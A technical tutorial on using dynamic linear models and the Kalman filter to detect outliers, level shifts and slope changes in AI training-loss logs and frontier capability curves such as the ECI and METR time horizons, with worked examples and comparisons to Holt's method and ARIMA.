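# Detecting trend shifts in AI training runs and capability curves with dynamic linear models

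## What has to be detected, and in which series

A dynamic linear model (DLM) is a statistical model that forecasts a series of measurements one value at a time. It assumes that the noisy readings reflect a hidden state, which in the simplest useful case has two parts: a level, the underlying value of the series now, and a slope, the change in that value per unit of time. The state may drift a little between readings. The model uses its current estimate of the state to forecast the next reading and to calculate a standard deviation for that forecast. When the reading arrives, a recursive formula called the Kalman filter corrects the estimate. A straight line through the same data would have a single slope throughout. The *Dynamic linear model tutorial*, a guide for work on climate records, presents the DLM as a way to avoid assuming a constant slope.

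Because each forecast comes with an uncertainty range, a dynamic linear model can also serve as a monitor. Readings far outside that range are evidence that the series has changed course. People in AI want such evidence for two purposes. One is to monitor the training of a single large model, which can go wrong within minutes and waste expensive computing time. The other is to track the progress of the whole field and see whether the best systems are improving faster now than they were a year ago.

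### The log of a training run

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. At each training step, the software feeds the model a batch of text and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted that batch. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, and moves the parameters a little that way. The learning rate sets the size of the move. The gradient norm measures the overall size of the gradient, and an unusually large value suggests an unusually large correction. From time to time the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which the run can resume.

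The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents the training of six open models. Four of them trained for 1.1 million steps on batches of about 20 million tokens, and the largest for 450,000 steps on batches of about 34 million. The software logged the loss at every step and saved a checkpoint roughly every 250 steps. In the second phase of the largest model's training, the loss was 1.01 by step 50,000 and averaged 0.98 over the last thousand steps, near step 240,000, a fall of less than two ten-millionths per step. Judging by the figures the team gives for a stray value in the first phase, the loss ordinarily fluctuated by around 0.01 from one batch to the next, tens of thousands of times more than that. A loss log therefore shows the level of the loss very well, but it shows the slope only over thousands of steps.

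### Benchmarks, the ECI and the time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. A capability curve plots such a measure against training steps or, for comparisons across the industry, release dates. A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-run progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that bad and terrible models both score near 0%, while good and superb models both score near 100%. It adds that models improve quickly, so they spend little time in the middle range, where scores are informative.

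That paper supplies the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Much like a chess rating, it credits models more for success on hard benchmarks than on easy ones. A statistical fit estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. The current fit covers 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The unit is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A slope in points per year therefore means nothing by itself, but Epoch AI explains that a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress.

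The other common yardstick is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR uses their times to measure difficulty. Each AI model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the human time for a task to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 itself usually finishes much sooner than a person would, and the figure does not imply that it can do every two-hour job.

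Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Because this growth is multiplicative, Epoch AI takes the logarithm before looking for trends, so that a constant doubling time gives a straight line and a shorter doubling time gives a steeper one.

METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours, so in November 2026 it added tasks that would take people far longer (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own account of the update, adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

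Most interest is in the frontier, the models that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out, but this series is very short. Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 list 23 record-setting models since March 2023, in separate sequences of 10 conventional models and 13 "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Only 18 remain if the sequences are merged and each model must beat every earlier model of either type. Within the two sequences, successive records are 16 to 352 days apart. Each point is also far less certain than a logged loss. Cotra gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the old pace.

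A monitor for a training run has up to a million closely spaced readings, all taken with the same measure, while a monitor for frontier capabilities has perhaps twenty, taken at irregular dates with a measure that is constantly revised.

### Outliers, level shifts and slope changes

Three kinds of change matter in both series. An outlier is a single stray value, after which the series continues as before. A level shift is a lasting jump that leaves the growth rate unchanged. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate. Suppose a series has been rising by 2 each period and reached 106 in period 4. The forecast for period 5 is 108, but the reading is 114.

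| Period | No change | Outlier | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 5 | 108 | 114 | 114 | 114 |
| 6 | 110 | 110 | 116 | 122 |
| 7 | 112 | 112 | 118 | 130 |

In period 5 the forecast error is 6 whichever change occurred, so no method can tell the three apart from that reading alone. In period 6 the readings for the three changes are spaced 6 points apart. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 3, that spacing gives a fair indication of which change occurred, but the identification could still be wrong.

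The table also makes the slope change look too easy to detect, because the growth rate has to quadruple, from 2 to 8, for the columns to agree in period 5. If the rate only doubled, from 2 to 4, the readings would be 110, 114 and 118, which exceed the old trend by 2, 4 and 6. The first excess would be lost in the noise. A moderate slope change often starts without any observation that stands out, and it is the hardest of the three changes to catch quickly.

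Real series contain all of these. In the largest *K2-Horizon* run, the loss once jumped from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07 for one step, and training continued unharmed. When the team later switched to a new data mixture and restarted the optimizer, the average loss rose from 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the old phase to 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the new one. The engineers had caused this level shift, but a monitor without that information would have raised an alarm. Loss logs also contain an intermediate form, the loss spike, which is a sharp rise that is usually brief but can last from one step to hundreds. One spike in the same run took the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4 and held it above 2 for 151 steps.

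Capability curves have outliers too. At one checkpoint of a smaller *K2-Horizon* model, scores on two benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics dropped by about 28 and 15 percentage points, and both had recovered by the next checkpoint. The training loss did not spike at the same time, so monitoring the loss alone would have missed the drop.

The ECI frontier is the best example of a slope change. Epoch AI estimates that it grows by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, and by 6 for conventional ones. If growth rose from 6 to 14 points a year with no jump in level, the frontier would be only 2 points above the old trend after three months. Epoch's 90% interval for one recent record-holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, is about 6 points wide.

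### How early is early enough

An alarm's performance has two measures. The detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm, in steps or days, and the false alarm rate is how often the monitor signals when nothing has changed. A more sensitive setting shortens the delay but produces more false alarms, and how much this matters depends on the number of readings. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed and the monitor signals whenever an error exceeds three standard deviations in either direction. This happens by chance about 27 times in 10,000. The monitor would then give roughly 3,000 false alarms over 1.1 million training steps, but would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of giving any over 18 frontier records.

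An engineer who sees the loss climb has minutes, or at most hours, to decide whether to let the run continue, resume from the latest checkpoint or roll back to an earlier one. In the largest *K2-Horizon* run, an automatic monitor checked the loss every 30 minutes, so a fault could last half an hour before the monitor could catch it. The team deleted most of the older checkpoints to save storage, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. If an alarm comes before the deletion, the team has to repeat the steps since the fault plus at most 250 earlier ones, which are about 8 billion tokens for the largest model. After the deletion, the nearest sound checkpoint may be up to 5,000 steps before the fault, which is 168 billion tokens, or about 1% of the whole run. For this user, an alarm is early enough if it arrives before the nearby checkpoints are deleted, though an even earlier one reduces the training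 that has to be repeated.

A laboratory, an outside evaluator or a government has a slower decision to make about whether progress has changed pace enough to justify stricter safeguards or a formal inquiry. For example, from August to October 2026 METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR took 11 weeks and estimated that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, so the estimate rests largely on material the public cannot inspect.

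On the same day, 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold. That judgement became public nearly four months after the date it concerned. An alarm based on public data would have to come much sooner to add anything.

Ho and colleagues offer their method as a possible early warning, but it is uncertain whether the warning would come early enough. In simulations, they reliably detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. The simulations assume a single clean break, though, and they expect that a real acceleration might be more gradual. New ECI records have come on average 53 days apart since September 2024, so an analyst who wants two more records after the first odd one will wait about three and a half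 months. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a single model. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the index would rise 7 points during a three-month delay. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. But a false alarm may do more harm to a government than to an engineer, who loses some computing time and carries on. An official who has announced an acceleration that did not happen will have more trouble convincing people of the next warning.

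### Where the method comes from

Rudolf Kalman published his filter in 1960 as a way to estimate the state of a moving system from noisy measurements. P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens applied the same method to statistical forecasting in *Bayesian Forecasting* (1976). They dealt with the ambiguity in the table by running separate models for an undisturbed series, a stray value, a jump in level and a change in slope, and shifting weight among them as further readings arrived. Mike West and Harrison later wrote the standard textbook on the subject, *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models*, which covers forecast monitoring at length.

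Searches have turned up no published study that runs a full DLM monitor on the log of a large training run or on a frontier capability index, though one may exist, and a laboratory could use such a monitor privately. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, found 25 studies that extrapolate technological trends by quantitative methods, but they searched in October 2022, before either the ECI or the time horizon existed, so their review can't settle the question. The closest methods in current use are simpler. The *K2-Horizon* team monitored its largest run with fixed limits on the loss and later counted spikes by their distance from a rolling median, while Epoch fits straight lines to its record-holders. The case for using a DLM on AI data has to rest on how well detectors like these perform and on calculations from the numbers their makers have published.

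## Building the model and updating it with each observation

### The two equations

Every dynamic linear model has an observation equation, which links each reading to the hidden state, and an evolution equation, which links the state to its own previous value. Petris, Petrone and Campagnoli (2007), in *Dynamic Linear Models with R*, write them as

yₜ = Fₜθₜ + vₜ, with vₜ ∼ N(0, Vₜ)

θₜ = Gₜθₜ₋₁ + wₜ, with wₜ ∼ N(0, Wₜ)

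Here yₜ is the reading and θₜ is the state, a column of numbers. The matrix Gₜ carries the state forward by one period, and Fₜ converts the state into the value a noiseless reading would give. N(0, V) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V, the square of the standard deviation. The observation variance Vₜ describes how noisy each reading is. The evolution variance Wₜ describes how far the state may drift between readings, and it is a matrix when the state has several parts. The two noise terms are independent of each other and of their own past values. The model also needs a prior for the state before the first reading, θ₀ ∼ N(m₀, C₀), where m₀ is a best guess and C₀ describes how uncertain that guess is.

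The equations only add terms and multiply them by known numbers, so normal distributions stay normal from one period to the next. A mean and a variance therefore hold all the information that past readings provide about the state.

The version that matters most here is the local linear trend model, whose state consists of a level μₜ and a slope βₜ:

yₜ = μₜ + vₜ

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + βₜ₋₁ + w₁ₜ

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + w₂ₜ

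In each period the level rises by the slope, and both also change by a small random amount. The evolution variances, which set the size of these random changes, determine what kind of trend the model can represent. If both are zero, the trend is a straight line and the model reduces to ordinary regression on time. If only the slope variance is zero, the level wanders around a line of constant steepness. If only the level variance is zero, the trend bends but never jumps, and Commandeur and Koopman (2007), in *An Introduction to State Space Time Series Analysis*, call this the smooth trend model. Dropping the slope altogether leaves the local level model, a wandering level observed with noise.

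### One cycle of the Kalman filter

Suppose the estimate after the previous reading has mean mₜ₋₁ and variance Cₜ₋₁. When a new reading arrives, the Kalman filter goes through five steps (a prime marks a transposed matrix).

1. Predict the state: aₜ = Gₜmₜ₋₁, with variance Rₜ = GₜCₜ₋₁Gₜ′ + Wₜ.
2. Forecast the reading: fₜ = Fₜaₜ, with variance Qₜ = FₜRₜFₜ′ + Vₜ.
3. Compute the forecast error: eₜ = yₜ − fₜ. Dividing it by √Qₜ gives the standardized forecast error.
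4. Compute the gain, the share of the error to pass on to each part of the state: Kₜ = RₜFₜ′/Qₜ.
5. Update the estimate: mₜ = aₜ + Kₜeₜ, with variance Cₜ = Rₜ − KₜQₜKₜ′.

Suppose the estimated level is 100, with variance 1, and the estimated slope is 1, with variance 0.1. Their covariance is 0.2, which is positive, so if the true level is above its estimate, the true slope probably is too. The evolution variances are 0.1 for the level and 0.01 for the slope, and the observation variance is 4. The new reading is 105.

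The predicted level is 100 + 1 = 101, and the predicted slope is still 1. The variance of the predicted level is 1 + 2 × 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.6, which adds the old level variance, twice the covariance, the old slope variance and the variance of the new drift. The covariance becomes 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the slope variance becomes 0.11. The forecast for the reading is 101 with variance 1.6 + 4 = 5.6, or a standard deviation of 2.37.

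The forecast error is 4 and the standardized error is 4/2.37 = 1.69. If the model is right, an error at least this large in either direction occurs about one time in eleven, so this error is weak evidence of a change. The gain is 1.6/5.6 = 0.286 for the level and 0.3/5.6 = 0.054 for the slope. The new level is 101 + 0.286 × 4 = 102.14 and the new slope is 1 + 0.054 × 4 = 1.21, which makes the next forecast 103.36.

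| | Before | Predicted | After the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 101 | 102.14 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Variance of level | 1 | 1.6 | 1.14 |
| Covariance | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Variance of slope | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.094 |

Measurement noise accounts for 4 of the 5.6 units of forecast variance, so the update treats most of the forecast error as noise and moves the level by only 29% of the error. The update also changes the slope, which isn't measured directly, because a level above its forecast suggests that the series has been rising faster than estimated.

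The cycle needs only the previous estimate and its variance, so the software does not have to store or reprocess old readings. This suits a log with a million entries, though rounding errors can build up. Petris and colleagues warn that the textbook formula for Cₜ can produce negative variances, especially when the observation noise is small. Their software updates a factored form of Cₜ instead.

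With known variances, the gains and the forecast variance do not depend on the readings, so an analyst can calculate the width of the forecast intervals in advance. The basic recursion produces the same width whether earlier forecasts were good or bad, so a monitor needs a separate rule that examines the standardized errors to detect forecast failure.

In the example, the gains soon settle at about 0.30 for the level and 0.04 for the slope. Suppose the true slope then doubles from 1 to 2. Without noise, the next five forecast errors are 1.0, 1.7, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. They then shrink as the slope estimate approaches 2. The forecast standard deviation is 2.4, so the change in slope alone never produces an error as large as one standard deviation. After six readings, the slope estimate has covered about half of the change. The filter therefore adapts to a moderate change in slope without producing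 any forecast error that would look unusual by itself.

### Steadiness against speed

How quickly a filter adapts depends on the ratio of evolution variance to observation variance. *Forecasting*, a guide to a software package for these models, explains this with the two extremes of the local level model. The best forecast is the average of all past readings when there is no evolution variance, and the latest reading when there is no observation variance. Between these extremes, the weight on old readings decays exponentially, so the model is related to exponential smoothing.

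Petris and colleagues compare two settings on a standard test series, the annual flow of the Nile from 1871 to 1970. The observation variance is 15,100 in both. The evolution variance is 734 in one and 7,340 in the other, which gives long-run gains of about 0.20 and 0.50. The series is useful here because it contains an abrupt drop. The flow averaged 1,098 (in units of 100 million cubic metres) up to 1898 and 850 from 1899 onwards. Running both filters over the published data gives these figures, with standardized errors in brackets:

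| Year | Flow | Level, low ratio | Level, high ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 1,180 | 1,068 (1.0) | 1,085 (1.1) |
| 1888 | 799 | 1,015 (−2.0) | 944 (−1.7) |
| 1889 | 958 | 1,004 (−0.4) | 951 (0.1) |
| 1898 | 1,100 | 1,130 (−0.3) | 1,114 (−0.2) |
| 1899 | 774 | 1,060 (−2.6) | 946 (−2.0) |
| 1900 | 840 | 1,016 (−1.6) | 893 (−0.6) |
| 1901 | 874 | 988 (−1.0) | 884 (−0.1) |
| 1902 | 694 | 930 (−2.1) | 790 (−1.1) |

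The high-ratio filter's estimate had made most of the lasting drop by 1900, while the low-ratio filter's estimate was still well above the new average in 1902. But the high-ratio filter also reacted strongly to a single dry year, 1888, when its estimate fell by 142, compared with 53 for the low-ratio filter.

The 1899 drop produced a larger standardized error in the slow filter than in the fast one, and the slow filter's errors stayed large and negative in the years that followed. The fast filter had wider forecast intervals and adapted at once, so its standardized errors after 1899 were small. An analyst who wants the best current estimate may therefore prefer a higher ratio than one who wants an alarm.

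The effect is stronger for a change of slope. If we keep the worked example's variances but fix the slope at its old value of 1, only the level can drift. When the true slope doubles, the average forecast error climbs to 1.7 standard deviations after five readings and 2.5 after ten, and eventually levels off at 3.2. With a drifting slope, it peaked below one. A model with a fixed slope would be a poor guide to the new growth rate, but it would make the change much easier to detect.

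### Setting the variances

The *Dynamic linear model tutorial* lists three ways to choose the variances: setting them from knowledge of the subject, estimating them by maximum likelihood, or averaging over plausible values by simulation. For the Nile data, the tutorial first sets the standard deviation of the slope's yearly drift at 1.65 by judgement. Maximum likelihood then gives 1.58, so the choice between these two methods hardly mattered for that series.

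Maximum likelihood means finding the variances under which the observed series would have been most probable. The Kalman filter supplies everything this requires, because apart from a constant the logarithm of the likelihood is

−½ Σ (log Qₜ + eₜ²/Qₜ)

The first term penalises needlessly wide uncertainty, and the second penalises forecasts that miss by more than their stated uncertainty. For a single reading, the best Qₜ would be the squared error. Over a whole series, the method picks variances that make the stated uncertainty match the typical size of the errors.

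The method's weakness is that a series contains little information about slow drift. Petris and colleagues fit a local level model to 87 years of rainfall at Lake Superior and estimate the observation variance at 9.47, with a standard error of 1.51. They estimate the evolution variance at 0.12, with a standard error of 0.10, so the true value could plausibly be almost zero or more than twice the estimate. The frontier series has about 18 points and would contain even less information. The likelihood can also have several peaks, so Petris and colleagues advise starting the search from several places and comparing the results. R Documentation's *StructTS*, the manual page for a common fitting routine, states that optimization is "a lot harder than many of the references admit".

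Averaging over plausible variances by simulation, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo, accounts more fully for this uncertainty. However, Petris and colleagues point out that each new reading requires a new simulation. That is practical for an index that gains a record every couple of months, but it would be impractical at every step of a training run.

#### Discount factors

Many forecasters use a discount factor δ instead of estimating the evolution variance. Old information then becomes less reliable by a fixed percentage with each time step. If Pₜ = GₜCₜ₋₁Gₜ′ is the variance the predicted state would have without new drift, the filter uses Rₜ = Pₜ/δ, which is the same as setting Wₜ = Pₜ(1 − δ)/δ. In the worked example, a discount factor of 0.9 raises the variance of the predicted level from 1.5 to 1.67, compared with 1.6 under the explicit evolution variance. The next forecast becomes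 103.41 instead of 103.36.

*Discounting*, a set of lecture notes, recommends discount factors δ between 0.9 and 0.99, as do Petris and colleagues. The filter's memory is roughly 1/(1 − δ) readings, so these values give a memory of 10 to 100 readings, which would be much too short for estimating the slope of a training loss. In the largest *K2-Horizon* run, the slope can be distinguished from the noise only over 5,000 steps or more, even if the noise is independent from step to step. This requires a discount factor of about 0.9998. On the frontier, by contrast, even a factor of 0.9 gives a memory that covers more than half of the available records.

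One way to choose δ is to compare forecasts. On the rainfall series, Petris and colleagues obtain these mean squared forecast errors:

| Discount factor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no drift) | 21.5 |
| 0.9 | 19.9 |
| 0.8 | 20.3 |
| 0.7 | 21.0 |

The best setting of δ beats the worst by only about 7% in forecast accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a weak guide to choosing δ, and the analyst has some freedom to choose it for its effect on detection.

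A single discount factor also forces the level and the slope to be discounted at the same rate. The standard solution is to discount separate blocks of the state at different rates, as *Simultaneous Graphical Dynamic Modeling* (2024) does for trend terms and the influence of other series. A monitor could then let the level move freely and keep the slope nearly fixed. *Bayes linear covariance matrix adjustment* describes methods for learning the evolution variance, including discounting, as mostly ad hoc. That criticism is fair, since δ does not estimate any real quantity. But δ is a single number that is easy to interpret, and with 18 readings a formal estimate may be no better founded.

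#### Learning the observation variance

The observation variance is easier to learn, because every forecast error provides information about it. *Dynamic Ordering Learning in Multivariate Forecasting* (2021) gives a simple recursion that multiplies the current estimate by (r + z²)/(r + 1), where r is the weight of past evidence, counted in readings, and z is the latest standardized error. An error of typical size leaves the estimate unchanged. In the worked example z² is 2.86, so with r = 10 the estimate would rise from 4 to 4.68.

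Forecasts are less certain when the variance is estimated rather than known. Carvalho's *Time Series and Dynamic Models* shows that the forecast then follows Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. With ten readings' worth of evidence about the variance, about 1.3% of standardized errors lie beyond three in either direction, compared with 0.27% under the normal. A threshold of three chosen from the normal table would therefore produce about five times as many false alarms as intended.

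The noise may also change over time. *Bayesian Forecasting of Stock Returns on the JSE using Simultaneous Graphical Dynamic Linear Models* (2023) uses one discount factor for the state and another for the observation variance, so older evidence about the noise also counts for less. This is risky for a monitor, because the first large errors after a real shift raise the noise estimate and make later errors look less unusual. It is safer to update the noise estimate slowly, or to pause its updates while the errors are unusually large.

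### Starting values and missing readings

A filter needs an initial estimate. One option is a diffuse prior, with a variance so large that the first readings override the initial guess. In their Nile example, Petris and colleagues start the level at 0 with a variance of 10 million, and the first reading of 1,120 moves the estimate to 1,118. A trend model needs two readings before it can estimate the slope, and several more before its forecasts are precise enough for an error to be informative.

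The alternative is an informative prior based on earlier knowledge. For a new training run, earlier and smaller runs could supply it. In *West & Harrison, Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models*, a post on a statistics software forum, TomDoan writes that West and Harrison's textbook, unlike several other standard texts, uses informative priors because it deals with small data sets and changing conditions. The AI frontier has both, and a diffuse prior there would use up much of the record before monitoring could begin. But a confident prior that is wrong will cause large forecast errors and may set off an alarm at the start.

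*Linear Gaussian State Space Models* explains that the filter handles a missing reading simply by running the prediction step and skipping the update. If the reading of 105 had never arrived, the estimated level would be 101 and the next forecast would be 102, with a variance of 6.41, compared with 5.77 after a normal update. The same rule extends to readings at uneven intervals.

If the filter divides the variance by the discount factor δ at every skipped step, the variance grows exponentially. Ten missing readings at δ = 0.9 multiply it by 2.9, on top of the growth that the trend itself causes. *Discounting* recommends calculating the implied evolution variance once, at the start of the gap, and adding the same amount at each step.

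### Filtering and smoothing

The Kalman filter estimates the state at time t from the readings up to time t. Once the whole series is available, a second recursion called the smoother works backwards and revises each estimate in the light of what came later. If sₜ is the smoothed estimate,

sₜ = mₜ + CₜGₜ₊₁′Rₜ₊₁⁻¹(sₜ₊₁ − aₜ₊₁)

The correction depends on how far the next period's smoothed state differs from the filter's prediction of it. Smoothed estimates are more precise than filtered ones. Petris and colleagues, using the maximum likelihood variances, report a variance of 4,031 for the filtered level in the middle of the Nile series and 2,326 for the smoothed level.

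The extra precision comes from using later readings, so smoothed estimates can't be used to test early warning. With the same Nile variances, the smoothed level gives about 42% of its weight to later readings. If the true level drops suddenly, the smoothed estimate for the period just before the drop includes about 42% of it. The decline then seems to start early on a chart of smoothed values, and a monitor judged on that chart would appear to have detected it early. Only the filtered estimates and one-step forecast errors show what an observer could have known at the time.

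The variances can also introduce hindsight. The maximum likelihood values for the Nile are estimated from all 100 years of data, including the drop of 1899, so a filter that starts in 1871 with those values uses information that nobody had then. A fair test has to set the variances using only data from before the test period.

Smoothing is still useful after an alarm because it uses all the available readings. It can help an engineer decide which checkpoint predates a fault, or help an analyst date an acceleration.

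### When the fitted model is wrong

#### A slope variance of zero

Maximum likelihood often puts an evolution variance at exactly zero, and the *StructTS* manual calls such fits "quite common". A zero estimate is sometimes right. Commandeur and Koopman fit the local linear trend model to monthly numbers of British drivers killed or seriously injured and obtain a slope variance of 0.000000000015. They conclude that the slope is effectively constant and that the model doesn't need it. For road deaths in Finland, the level variance goes to zero, while the slope clearly changes over the years.

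But the estimate can also be zero when the drift is real. *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (Stock and Watson, 1998) reports how often this happens for a slowly drifting level. One of its cases corresponds to a series of 100 readings in which the standard deviation of the drift per period is 5% of that of the noise. In that case, one version of maximum likelihood returned zero 65% of the time, and another, which differs only in how it treats the starting level, did so 35% of the time. *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component in the Local Level Model* (Shephard and Harvey, 1990) had already reported that the starting conditions were crucial when the true variance is zero.

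Stock and Watson applied the model to the growth rate of American output per person, so the drifting level represented trend growth. Average growth fell from 2.46% a year in 1947–1970 to 1.22% in 1970–1995, but the version more prone to estimating zero drift gave a flat trend of 1.80%. The largest drift estimate from their own method, which was designed to be too high as often as too low, implied that trend growth fell from 2.16% to 1.47%. None of their tests could rule out constant trend growth. The data were compatible with both no slowdown in the trend and a large one, a range of possibilities that the flat estimate did not show.

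Stock and Watson's remedy can also go wrong when it is applied to a misspecified model. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams estimates of the natural rate of interest* examines a well-known example. In simulations where the true drift was zero, that procedure gave estimates that were much too large. For monitoring AI progress, it seems wiser to set the slope variance by judgement and report how the conclusions change when it is halved or doubled.

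#### Variances fitted across a break

The opposite error occurs when the data used for fitting already contain an abrupt change. Suppose the slope jumps once in 100 readings, from 1 to 3, and is otherwise constant. The average squared change in slope is then about 0.04 per period, four times the evolution variance in the worked example. In a model fitted to those data, the slope drifts a little every period. Its forecast intervals are too wide in calm periods, and the next jump will look less surprising than it should.

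American output is again the standard example. Perron and Wada (2009) argue in *Let's take a break* that several popular methods give a wrong picture of its history because they ignore a single change in the slope of the trend. Once they include that change in the model, they find no random movement in the trend except in a few periods around 1973, so most of what had looked like continual drift came from one event.

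The same mistake is easy to make with the ECI frontier, because its pace changed when reasoning models appeared. If the variances were fitted to the whole record, a doubling of the pace would count as ordinary drift, and a monitor using them would be slow to flag another. An analyst can fit the variances within one regime, though this leaves even fewer points. Another solution is to draw the random pushes from a mixture of distributions, so that most are small and a few are very large. *Measuring Business Cycles with Structural Breaks and Outliers* (Perron and Wada, 2015) uses such a model to handle outliers and sudden changes of level and slope.

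#### Errors that are not independent

If the model is right, each forecast error is independent of the earlier ones. In practice, the errors often form runs or cycles. Commandeur and Koopman's trend model for British drivers leaves a correlation of 0.53 between errors twelve months apart, when chance alone would rarely produce more than 0.14. The model has no seasonal term, so the seasonal pattern ends up in the errors.

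Correlated noise can be mistaken for a change in level because it produces several high readings in a row. If neighbouring noise terms have a correlation of 0.6 that fades geometrically with lag, the variance of a long average is four times what it would be with independent noise. The average therefore strays about twice as far as expected under a model that assumes independence, and any alarm based on accumulated errors will sound too often.

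A common fix is to model the noise as autoregressive, meaning that each value depends partly on earlier ones, as Stock and Watson did with four past quarters. The *Dynamic linear model tutorial* shows how to add such a component to the state, but warns that correlated errors may reflect something systematic that the model leaves out. A flexible noise term could then absorb the change the monitor is meant to detect. After the Nile fell in 1899, the low-ratio filter's errors were negative four years in a row, and nobody could have told from those errors alone whether they reflected correlated noise or a lasting drop. The analyst should therefore check for correlation, and model it if necessary, on a stretch of data with no known change before using the monitor.

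## Choosing between a dynamic linear model, Holt-Winters and SARIMA

A DLM needs variances, a prior and some matrix algebra before it produces a forecast. Holt-Winters smoothing and SARIMA, two older methods, need less preparation. Holt-Winters corrects a level, a slope and a seasonal pattern by fixed fractions of each forecast error. SARIMA takes differences of the series and models the correlations that remain. All three can produce the same forecasts for a series with only a level and a slope, so the choice depends mainly on how they handle short, uneven or disturbed series, and on what their errors look like after a change.

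### Holt's method and the settled filter

Holt's method dates from 1957 and keeps a running level ℓ and slope b. Abrami, Aravkin and Kim (2017), in *Time Series Using Exponential Smoothing Cells*, write it in this form:

forecast of yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁

ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)bₜ₋₁

Here α and β are constants, usually between 0 and 1, and β is unrelated to the DLM's slope βₜ. If eₜ is the forecast error, the two updates become

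ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + αβeₜ

The Kalman filter for the local linear trend model makes the same update, with its gains in place of α and αβ. Holt's constants are fixed, while the Kalman gains start high and fall as the estimates become more precise. *Statistical Foundations of Exponential Smoothing* (Snyder, 1988) explains that the gains converge, so in a long series the filter reduces to exponential smoothing.

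With the variances of the earlier worked example and a diffuse prior, the gains fall as follows:

| Reading | Gain for level | Gain for slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.064 |
| 15 | 0.31 | 0.044 |
| Settled | 0.30 | 0.042 |

Holt's method with α = 0.30 and β = 0.14 reproduces the filter once its gain has settled. In this example the two differ noticeably only over about the first 15 readings. A loss filter with a memory of 5,000 steps would take perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 steps to settle, a small part of a million-step run. But the frontier record has only about 18 readings, so the gain would be changing through most of it, and Holt's fixed constants would give the early readings too little weight and the starting guess too much.

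### The ARIMA form

An autoregressive integrated moving average model, or ARIMA(p, d, q), differences the series d times, then predicts the differenced series from its p latest values and the q latest forecast errors. Box and Jenkins developed a procedure for choosing p, d and q from the correlations in the data, so older papers often call the whole approach Box-Jenkins.

The second difference of a series, Δ²yₜ = yₜ − 2yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₂, is the change in its rate of change. For the local linear trend model it equals

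Δ²yₜ = w₂,ₜ₋₁ + (w₁,ₜ − w₁,ₜ₋₁) + (vₜ − 2vₜ₋₁ + vₜ₋₂)

The level and slope have dropped out, and only noise terms remain. They reach back two periods, so second differences more than two periods apart are uncorrelated. A weighted sum of the current error and the two before it has the same property, which makes the series an ARIMA(0,2,2). Its coefficients follow from the settled gains:

Δ²yₜ = eₜ − (2 − α − αβ)eₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₂

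In the worked example the two coefficients are −1.66 and 0.70.

A local linear trend DLM with independent noise terms can represent only some ARIMA(0,2,2) models. According to the textbook chapter *Conventional State Space Models*, the DLM requires the correlation between neighbouring second differences to lie between −0.667 and 0, while an ARIMA(0,2,2) allows any value between −0.707 and 0.707. In terms of Holt's constants, the DLM's three variances can all be non-negative only if α ≤ 1 and β ≤ α/(2 − α). With α = 0.3, for example, β cannot exceed 0.18.

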